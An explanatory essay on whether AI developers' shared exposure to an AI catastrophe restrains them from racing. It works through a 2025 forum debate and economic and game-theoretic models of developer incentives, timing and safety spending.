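# Do AI developers slow down because they share the risk?

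## The claim that developers share the danger

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that would match the most capable people at almost every kind of mental work. Leaders of several of these companies have said publicly that this could end in disaster for humanity, but they are still moving ahead quickly.

Some people argue that AI is less alarming because its developers would also be victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI system. A catastrophe here means a disaster that also destroys the developers' own lives or everything they stood to gain, and a developer means the company or the people who lead it. Cigarette makers and producers of leaded petrol could keep their profits while customers and strangers fell ill, but an AI developer could not escape the harm from a catastrophe in this way.

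In its strongest form, the claim depends only on developers wanting to stay alive and keep their money. This self-interest would restrain a secret project as well as a public one, because no regulator has to spot the danger and no court has to assign blame. The restraint would also grow stronger as the stakes rise, because a worse catastrophe is harder to escape. If all this is right, AI companies already have a good reason to choose pacing (developing more slowly on purpose, or pausing, so that safety work can catch up) over racing (developing as fast as possible), and it would be a mistake to treat them like polluters.

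A developer has shared exposure when a catastrophe caused by its AI would harm the developer along with everyone else. Whether shared exposure changes how fast a developer chooses to move is a separate question from how large the risk is, because a developer can share fully in a tiny risk or an enormous one.

### Externalities, equilibria, hazard and added risk

The contrast with polluters rests on the economic idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses. For example, a man who burns wet leaves to tidy his lawn exposes his neighbours to the smoke. In *Is Climate Change an Externality*, Madison Condon recounts how the economist Alfred Pigou argued in 1920 that private deals can harm third parties who receive no compensation, and that prices then fail to reflect the true cost of what people buy. Pigou proposed a tax equal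 to the harm, which would make the market "internalize" it. Condon was discussing a book on the history of the idea by Alyssa Battistoni, who locates its core in the gap between private and social interests.

In these terms, the claim is that the developer's own risk of losing life and fortune in an AI catastrophe already acts as a Pigouvian tax. But a Pigouvian tax has to equal the whole of the harm to others, and the developer's own loss may not. Consider a bus driver with fifty passengers. He does not want to crash, but if he cares only about his own life, he will drive the full bus exactly as he would drive it empty, even though a crash would now kill fifty-one people. He could lose everything he has, yet that is only about a fiftieth of the total loss. Most of the confusion about shared exposure comes from treating the risk of losing everything one has as if it were the risk of bearing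 the whole loss.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Two bakers in a village both open at seven and split the trade. One starts opening at six and takes the early customers, so the other does the same, and before long both are up at four, selling the same bread to the same people. Each would prefer the old hours. Neither can go back to them alone without losing business, so four o'clock is an equilibrium, and a poor one. (Plenty of equilibria are harmless: everyone driving on the left is one.)

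Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a year adds up to about a 9.6% chance of catastrophe over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Slowing down may lower the hazard in later years, but it may also add years in which something can go wrong, so its value depends on how developers use the extra time. Suppose a developer waits two years while the hazard from everyone else's systems stays at 1%. If safety work done in those two years halves the hazard for the following ten, the total chance over the twelve years is about 6.8%, lower than the 9.6% for ten years without the wait. If nobody learns anything in those two years and the hazard stays at 1%, the total is about 11.4%.

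Added risk is the increase in the chance of catastrophe caused by one developer's choice, given what the others do. A camper who lights a fire in a dry and empty forest creates nearly all of the danger himself. In a forest where a hundred campfires are already burning, one more adds very little danger. The camper is just as exposed to a forest fire in both cases, but in the second, putting out his own fire does not make him much safer.

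### Harms that stay with other people

The claim applies to only some of what people call "AI risk". When a company's software replaces clerks or translators, they lose their wages and the company gains a sale. When a criminal uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner bears the loss. If an AI system misdirects a crane or misreads a scan in one hospital, the victims are the people who happened to be there. These are ordinary externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than the developer. Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity may make the developer bear some of the harm, but then the restraint comes from law and custom, which work only where somebody enforces them.

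A harm can be very large and still not affect the developer. An epidemic that killed millions on one continent could leave a developer on another unharmed and still in business. A harm that took thirty years to build up might arrive after today's executives had sold their shares. The hardest case for the claim is an AI system that worked exactly as its owner wished and gave that owner power over everybody else. This could be a disaster for the rest of the world, but the owner would have won the prize, meaning the profit, power or influence a developer gains by being ahead of its rivals. Shared exposure gives no protection against that outcome, and fear of it is one of the main reasons people give for hurrying.

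### The exchange of May 2025

The clearest statement of both sides comes from an argument in a comment section. On 10 May 2025, Nate Sharpe posted *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He argued that declining to build AGI until it is much safer is a coherent option that hardly anyone discusses. He blamed the rush on a coordination problem, in which everyone might privately think it madness to race ahead, but nobody wants to hold back while others surge forward.

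Matthew Barnett, who is building an AI company called Mechanize and openly works to speed up AI, disputed this the next day. He acknowledges that he stands to profit, and says he held his views for years before he had a financial stake in them. He considers the risk of human extinction from AI credible but small.

Barnett's comment under Sharpe's post relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones. In that model a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everyone, weighs the extra consumption growth from faster AI against the extra chance of extinction, and stops where the two balance. (Barnett notes that Jones strictly models a yes-or-no choice about stopping, not a choice of pace, but thinks the difference is unimportant for his purpose.) The same people enjoy the growth and face the extinction, so Barnett argued that this is not a tragedy of the commons, where each herder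 adds a cow to a shared pasture because he keeps the milk while the whole village bears the overgrazing.

He gave three grounds for thinking that the real world resembles the model. Extinction would kill the engineers and investors along with everyone else, so they cannot shift the harm onto outsiders. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also spread widely rather than go only to the company that finishes first. And the leading companies hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out, while their founders and staff live in what he called the "blast radius". Each developer's own interests therefore already include much of the harm and benefit to society. He concluded that if developers appear to be racing, the explanation is that they disagree about how fast the risk rises and how much growth is worth, without any need for a trap.

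The appeal to Jones is weaker than it seems. A planner's model has a single decision-maker, so it cannot show that rivalry is harmless. It describes what everyone together ought to want. Whether separate developers would make the same choice if each looked after itself depends entirely on Barnett's three grounds, which Carl Shulman challenged.

Shulman puts the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at 10% or more, though he would not want a permanent ban. He objected to the second ground, arguing that the benefits driving the competition are not the broadly shared ones. Leaders such as Elon Musk want to reach AGI before people they distrust, and he traced the founding and funding of OpenAI largely to Musk's fear of what Google's leadership might do with it. Companies also compete to survive. A developer whose models are a few months behind may sell access at a loss while its competitors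 earn margins of 50%. A leader in that position can reason that an AI that kills everyone will kill them whether they or a rival built it, that their rivals are at least as dangerous as they are, and that only those who move fast will gain from controlling AGI. They can conclude that they should accept a little more danger for a better chance of winning. Shulman remarks that self-serving bias makes it easier for them to believe their rivals are at least as dangerous. He says that under competition each actor internalizes "only the increment of risk over their competitor".

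A made-up example shows how far such increments can go. Two developers each have a 50% chance of finishing first, and whichever system finishes first carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. One developer cuts a corner, which raises its own system's risk to 12% and its chance of winning to 60%. The overall chance of catastrophe becomes 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 10%, or 11.2%. The developer has gained ten percentage points in its chance of winning for 1.2 points of added risk, and it may well think that worthwhile. Its rival then cuts the same corner for the same reason, which returns them both to a 50% chance of winning but leaves the risk at 12%. After five such rounds the risk is 20%, although neither developer ever took a step that added more than 1.2 points. This is Shulman's ratchet, in which every increment sets a worse baseline for the next. He added that disagreement about the risk increases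 the danger, because the least worried developer sets the baseline for everyone else.

The developers' reasoning in this example has two faults. First, each developer's ten-point gain in its chance of winning was an equal loss for its rival, so together they gained nothing and made each other less safe, even without counting the billions of people who were not competing. Second, like the bus driver, each developer considered the added risk only to its own life. Counting only the added risk is not an error in itself, since a planner would also judge each step by how much it changed the total.

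In the replies that followed, Barnett called Musk unusual and said he thought executives like Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft want market share and profit rather than dominion. But he agreed that a slight lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, that developers may take on more risk because of it, and that AI would probably advance more slowly without competition. He did not accept that these effects are big enough to make the best pace for society meaningfully slower than the actual one. He pointed out that some pressures push the other way. Export controls and tariffs slow AI down at a cost spread over the whole world, while the officials who impose them get the credit. He also asked why, if developers really wanted everyone to slow down, they were not lobbying for it.

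That concession changes the argument. Whether the current pace is too fast for society depends on how much one values getting the benefits early. A person could think the pace is about right and still think that competition removes most of the restraint developers would otherwise show because they share the risk. The two men ended up disagreeing about how much of that restraint competition removes, and neither offered a measurement.

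### What the answer depends on

A rough formula helps to sort out what would count as one. A developer that cares only about itself gains by slowing down when

d × L > C

where L is what the developer would lose in a catastrophe, d is the amount by which its slowing down would cut the chance of one, and C is what it gives up by slowing. Because d and L are multiplied, a very large L achieves nothing if d is close to zero. A founder with a $10 billion stake who could lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand would save $10 million of expected wealth, plus a one-in-a-thousand chance of his life. He might spend more than that to avoid falling a month behind.

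The size of L depends on what the leaders care about. For a selfish leader, L includes only his own life and fortune. A leader who also cares about his children or humanity has a larger L and will behave less like the bus driver. In a company, the person who decides the release date may have much more or much less at stake than the shareholders.

The value of d can even be negative. In the same thread, Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down alone, without an agreement strong enough to hold, its lead over China would shrink, and both would reach the dangerous stage with less slack for safety work. A commenter writing as Larks, also under Sharpe's post, thought this was far from certain. The country that kept going might gain a large enough lead to be careful, might feel less hurried and pause too, or might slow down because it had been copying the leader all along. Shulman agreed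 that all three were possible but still expected the gap to close. They were discussing countries, but a company has the same reason to doubt that its own restraint would make anyone safer.

C includes more than profit and position. Barnett has written that advanced AI could spare many of his relatives from death or serious illness by speeding up medicine, and that they will probably die before it arrives if it is delayed by many years. A developer who thinks this way could lose loved ones through delay as well as through catastrophe, and so might choose to go fast even without rivals.

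All of these quantities are the developer's own estimates. Shulman agreed with Barnett that most heads of the big cloud companies see AI as ordinary business and do not believe in AGI. For them, L could be everything they have and the formula would still give no reason to slow down, because they take d to be zero. Even among people who believe in AGI, the wish to slow down may be rarer than the coordination story assumes. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he rejects the picture of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. He does not think that everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race, though he does think that humanity is taking far more risk than it should. Karnofsky is describing his own industry, so his account of its motives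 is not conclusive. But if he is right, fewer developers would support a speed limit binding all of them than Sharpe's account implies, and better evidence about the danger might slow some of them more than a promise from their rivals.

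## What a single developer stands to gain and lose

Suppose that only one company could build AGI, and it had no close rivals, so it could take two years or ten. If Karnofsky is right that many developers do not feel forced to race, their real situation is closer to this than it seems. This case is also the fairest test of the claim that developers slow down because they share the risk, since a lone developer cannot blame competitors for its speed. The question is whether its own interests would lead it to choose the speed that is best for everyone.

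### Two shares

Say that going ahead at some speed brings people a total benefit B, with a chance p of a catastrophe in which they lose L. (L now stands for everybody's loss, not only the developer's.) Society as a whole does well to proceed if

B > pL

The developer receives a share b of the benefit and bears a share h of the loss. If it looks only after itself, it proceeds if

bB > hpL

The highest risk worth taking is therefore B/L for society and (b/h) × B/L for the developer. These limits are equal exactly when b equals h, so a developer with 1% of the benefit and 1% of the loss makes the same choice as society, even though its stake is small. With 2% of the benefit and 1% of the loss, it accepts twice the risk that society should. With 1% of the benefit and 2% of the loss, it accepts half the risk that society should and withholds technology that people would be right to want.

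The bus driver with fifty passengers bears one fifty-first of the loss, but if everyone on board is as keen to get home as he is, he also gets one fifty-first of the benefit of arriving early. He therefore picks the same speed each passenger would have picked. If his employer pays him a bonus for every early arrival, that gives him a reason to drive faster than the passengers would choose.

### Counted in money

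American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). At that value, a 1% chance of death costs one person $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year. The same risk would cost a company of 5,000 people $500 million and the world's 8 billion people $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay $800 trillion, and poorer countries put a lower value on a life. But if every life counts equally, the company bears about one part in 1.6 million of the loss, whatever dollar value we put on a life.

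A single developer's share of the benefit is also small, though not nearly that small. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology becomes extra profit for the companies that introduce it. He concluded that producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" between 1948 and 2001, while consumers got most of the rest. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives his figure as about 2.2%.

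A company that received 2.2% of the benefit but bore all of the harm would be too cautious. An invention worth $10 billion to the public would earn its maker $220 million. If the maker also had to pay for $1 billion of harm, it would drop the idea, though the public would have come out $9 billion ahead. So Barnett's point that the benefits of AI would spread widely is a reason to expect developers to go too slowly if they bear the full loss. But the company's share of the benefit is about 35,000 times its share of the loss, which is one part in 1.6 million. On these figures, it would accept about 35,000 times the risk that suits the public.

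The gap narrows if the owners' fortunes count as well. At $10 million each, 5,000 lives come to $50 billion. If a catastrophe would also wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, the loss on the company's side rises to $1.05 trillion and the ratio falls to about 1,700, which is still very large. Nordhaus's figure of 2.2% is an average for ordinary American business over half a century, and a company that was the only maker of AGI might keep much more.

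Lawsuits can raise the developer's share of the loss, but only up to a point. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and its shareholders normally lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company with $100 billion in assets risks doing $1 trillion of harm, the threat of a lawsuit weighs on it as though the harm were $100 billion. It would weigh no more if the harm were $100 trillion. A person's own life has the same limit, since he can lose it only once. The strong form of the claim held that restraint grows with the stakes, but it stops growing once the developer has lost everything. After that, a larger disaster only makes h smaller. (If the disaster kills everyone, there is no court either.)

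A developer can understand the risk and still go ahead. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, gives the example of a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They value the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times as much as their career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would hurt them more than that, so they deploy the model. Grace adds that the harm may come decades after the decision, and that many people say they do not care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake.

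Grace's claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and it fits some people better than others. An engineer with a mortgage and a first large grant of shares has a lot to gain from a successful launch. If his life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of death is equivalent to losing $100,000, and his shares may well be worth more than that. A founder who already owns billions is in a different position.

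### Counted in years of life

Going from $10 billion to $20 billion changes very little about how a person lives. No amount of money can buy the founder a cure today for the disease that will otherwise kill him, or another fifty years in good health. He and everyone else might get these if AI goes well, and they all die if it goes badly. He therefore faces roughly the same bet as everyone else, risking an early death for a chance at a longer and better life. Counted this way, he has one eight-billionth of both the benefit and the loss, so b equals h, and the speed that is best for him is also best for the public.

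This is the best case for the claim. It is better than Barnett's argument that a catastrophe would destroy billions in equity, because it works only if the founder cares little about becoming richer.

The model behind Barnett's comment, which comes from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, also gives everyone equal shares of the benefit and the loss. The size of the population therefore cancels out of the answer, and a selfish average citizen would make the same choice as the planner. (A journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, followed in 2024.)

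In the simplest version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones estimates that the average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, or $250,000 against $40,000. A 1% risk is then an expected loss of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so another year of AI is worthwhile. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times their consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the start and it is best never to begin.

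How soon people should stop depends on the utility function, the rule that turns consumption into well-being. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should carry on for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a 33% chance of extinction along the way. Jones uses a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and in this case γ equals 1. At γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite consumption would lift it only about a sixth above today's level. People should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. At γ = 3, the total risk is about 2%.

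Jones also worked out a version in which AI brings a one-off risk of killing everyone. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting, with and without medical advances that raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
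| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Except in the top row, unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer, while longer life changes it enormously. Longer life and extinction risk are both measured in years of life, so extra years don't lose value the way extra spending does. Jones remarks that rich people would be much less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher consumption. In his γ = 2 version, someone who spends a hundred times the average values a year of life at about 700 times his own annual spending, so he would accept very little risk for more money. But he might still accept a risk of more than one in four for medicine that lengthened his life, and so would the average citizen in the model. When b equals h, the founder picks the same speed as the public would, which may still be very fast.

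The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result by counting only years of life. It compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The average living person has about 40 years left. If AI-driven medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the cutoff would be 33%.

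Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. The calculation behind that figure allows only two options, launching now or never, and ignores most people's dislike of gambling with their lives. When he adds the option of waiting while safety work lowers the risk, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Long waits are worthwhile only when the starting risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, people die of old age while the risk barely falls. In many of his cases, it is best to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can test the actual system. So even a selfish developer with no rivals would have some reason to slow down, mostly in the last stage before full deployment.

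A founder's interests match the public's when safety requires delay, because everyone loses years by waiting. Safety research is different, because the developer pays for it and everyone benefits. Suppose $1 billion of research would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $80 trillion to the world but only $50 million to a company of 5,000 people, so the company would not pay for the research out of concern for its own people's lives. In his 2025 paper, Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even for people who care nothing about future generations. But he assumed that one representative person chooses for the whole economy.

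In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) pointed out that even a country would not keep all the benefit of what it spent on a shared danger. She calculated that the United States spends on asteroid protection as though an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the benchmark that Jones uses. Her calculation rests on rough guesses, including one that the programme has halved the danger, and she allows that voters may simply be bad at judging tiny risks. Still, if whole countries underspend on shared dangers, a company probably will too. Underspending also affects the best speed, since waiting achieves little if nobody pays for the work that would make the wait useful.

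### Age, power and the unborn

Founders differ from the public in how long they have left to live. In Bostrom's basic timing model the best delay, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch. (If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once.) Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. A person who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait about four years. Someone with 40 years left should want to wait about eight months, and someone with 20 years left should not want to wait at all. A founder of forty in good health is close to the average person here, but an ailing one of seventy-five is not.

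People do not always want the launch date that this formula implies is best for them. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, an age at which the formula favours an early launch. But in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. People also care about their families. Bostrom thinks the effects of this roughly cancel out, because grandparents would want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young would want an earlier one for their grandparents'.

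Bostrom argues that people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and should want AGI sooner than people who are comfortable. By this reasoning, a rich and healthy founder should want to go a little more slowly than much of the public. If he wants to go faster than they do, he probably either thinks the risk is lower or wants something they will not get.

Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to hurry, but leaves them out of his calculations. They do not fit neatly into b, because a person who gains power over others does so at their expense, rather than by sharing in a benefit to society. Including such gains changes the developer's test to bB + G > hpL, where G is the part of these rewards that comes at other people's expense.

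G matters most when AI offers everyone else only a modest improvement. Suppose a founder expects to enjoy life after AGI twice as much as other people will, because he will be powerful and famous. If everyone can expect 1,400 years of life after AGI, then by Bostrom's first calculation, ordinary people would accept a risk of up to 97.1% and the founder up to 98.6%. If everyone can expect only 60 years, ordinary people would accept up to 33% and the founder up to 67%.

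A wider gap separates future generations from people alive today, including the founder. Unborn people would lose everything through extinction but almost nothing through a ten-year delay. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of a tenth of the population, since both give each living person a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse. Without any medical gains, the risk worth accepting in his model falls towards zero as future people count for more.

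Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, shows how wide this gap could be. If the yearly danger from everything other than the launch is x and safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate r, it is best to launch when that risk has fallen to x/(x + r). In Binder's example, r is 10% a year and the chance of human extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, so humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. A person with 40 years to live faces a yearly danger of 2.5%, mostly from illness and old age. If he cares only about himself, he should launch once the launch risk has fallen to 20%.

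A founder and a voter who both think this way would agree on 20%, and neither would notice anything wrong. Binder points out that if a new safety technique lowers the launch risk from 30% to 15%, a selfish founder who would have waited now launches, at a risk many times higher than humanity should accept. Founders who care about humanity's future would behave better, but out of concern for others rather than for themselves.

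Danger can also make people care less about the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) starts from the fact that people value a reward less if they may not live to enjoy it. A selfish person treats his own death and human extinction alike, since he loses the same years either way, while a parent doesn't, because his children could outlive him but not survive extinction. With an extinction risk of 5% a year, a benefit twenty years away is worth only 36% of what it would be worth in a safe world, even to someone who cares about his descendants as much as himself. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it.

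If Growiec and Prettner are right, a greater danger could weaken restraint. Their result is theoretical, though, and impatience does not always lead to an earlier launch. In Bostrom's models, impatience delays the launch when AI offers only extra centuries of life, because most of those years are far off. It can hasten the launch when AI would also make life much better straight away. Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception for people who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. A developer with no rivals fits that exception well, because it creates most of the danger itself and can reduce it by waiting.

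## When shared disaster turns a race into restraint

Waiting may do less to make a developer safer once it has a rival. How much less depends on what the rival does and how much danger a second racer adds.

Suppose two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50 and there is no chance of catastrophe. If only one races, it gets 100, the other gets nothing, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If both race, each gets 50 and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. In a catastrophe, each developer loses whatever it would have won, plus a further L.

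A lone racer can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × L, and the rival that held back can expect −0.1 × L. If both race, each can expect 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × L.

| What a developer can expect | L = 100 | L = 600 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 80 | 30 | −10 |
| It holds back alone | −10 | −60 | −100 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −47.5 | −107.5 |

At L = 100, each developer does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (80 rather than 50) or races (27.5 rather than −10). In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 27.5 each, although they would get 50 each if both held back.

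At L = 600, a developer whose rival holds back gets 50 by holding back and 30 by racing, so it holds back too. If the rival races, the developer gets −47.5 by racing and −60 by holding back, so it races. Each developer's best reply is to do what the other does, which makes this game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one where both hold back and a worse one where both race. The developers may end up in the worse one simply because each expects the other to race.

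The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma at L = 400. Above L = 850, including at L = 1,000, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the rival does. So fear of a shared disaster can stop a race between two selfish developers without any treaty or regulator, as the strong form of the claim requires.

The result is different if the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether one developer races or both do, and the other numbers stay the same. Against a rival that races, racing is then worth 45 − 0.1 × L and holding back is worth −0.1 × L. Racing is better by 45 however large L is, because the developer faces the same danger either way.

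A large L still has some effect if the developer is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose the second racer adds no risk. When L is 600, a developer should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 69% chance that its rival will hold back too. When L is 10,000, a 5% chance is enough. At that chance, the rival will probably race and the developer would lose a modest prize by holding back, but it would avoid starting a very dangerous race if the rival holds back.

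Katja Grace, writing in Time in 2023, compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because he thinks someone else might sprint less carefully. Grace argues that the best move for an individual may still be to go slowly. She also lists several factors that could change the situation, including how much the danger rises when one more party speeds up.

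### Teams that trade safety for speed

Developers can also skip some precautions without skipping all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model of how far they would go. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

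A team that builds a working AI gets 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.)

The model represents shared exposure through enmity, e, which measures how bad losing the race would be for a team compared with a disaster. A team that would lose a hundred times as much in a disaster as by coming second has an enmity of only 0.01. Teams with enmity this low take full precautions in most versions of the race. The race is dangerous when coming second seems nearly as bad as a disaster.

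In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because winning is better than losing by e and the AI works with probability s. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

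s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

A team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The benefit of cutting corners on safety doesn't shrink in the same way. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%, even though a disaster would be just as bad for each team.

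If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so more capable teams take more precautions. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Any more precautions would give the second team a reason to cut corners and overtake. When the two teams are equally capable, the leader takes no precautions.

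The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the danger throughout the model, while more teams and more information raise it here but can lower it in other cases. Extra teams can help when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Making capabilities public can also help. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public.

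### Luck, laggards and the least careful rival

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, so cutting one more corner is very tempting. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the weaker side sometimes wins. The parameter m sets how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the winner is a matter of luck, and as m becomes infinite the model approaches the 2013 one. In the paper's main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is above about 6. Below that, publicity makes the race safer, because states often discover that they are too far apart in capability for racing to be worthwhile.

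Secrecy can also lead a state to race against a lead that does not exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the late 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

It is hard to say what m would be for AI. In an earlier draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) suggest that a lead is likely to be decisive if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and less so if researchers still need to find the right algorithm. The first case is more dangerous.

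Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When either system could kill both sides, each side has less control over the total risk, relies on the other to be careful, and takes fewer precautions itself. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities, safety at the highest level of enmity can fall to half of what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered.

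Unlike these models, the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows states to wait. Two states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or keep learning. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster. If a state waits long enough to master the technology, the danger disappears. Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster is always worse for a state than losing.

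Even so, the state that is behind may gamble. It waits if it is hopelessly far behind or doesn't much mind losing. But if it badly wants to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a fair chance of success, it deploys at once, since it may not get another opportunity. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

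The leader, meanwhile, may hurry to win before the laggard causes a disaster that would destroy them both. Shared risk therefore gives the leader a reason to speed up, but that reason disappears in a version of the model where an accident harms only the state that caused it.

Stafford and colleagues found that safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, a laggard holds off if its most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 17% each time a state deploys it. Above about 20%, the leader holds off too. A safety improvement that cut this risk from 21% to 16% would lead both states to deploy at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster could rise. Fear had been restraining them, and the improvement removed it. (The calculation assumes that the states always find the least dangerous equilibrium, so real behaviour could be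 worse.)

Some developers fear a catastrophe much more than others do. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, asks whether those developers would be more careful. Each player in his model chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of beating the others, but beyond some unknown point they kill everyone. All the players deploy something, so the loosest restrictions determine the risk for all of them.

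A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals is less likely to win and no less likely to die, so it loosens them until it matches the most reckless player. In every equilibrium without randomised strategies, all the players end up with the same restrictions, however much their fears differ. How loose these can be depends only on the player keenest to win. Shulman similarly said that the least worried developer sets the baseline. Polborn allows that a player who cares much less about winning might keep tighter restrictions than the others if loosening them cost money.

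Suppose that each of two rivals would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it could gain by winning. If looser restrictions help only moderately, so that a 10% edge in strength gives a 57% chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% under Polborn's formula. If the same edge gives a 95% chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe is about 42%. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium too, although Polborn suggests that the rivals might naturally settle on the best one, and would do so if they moved in turn.

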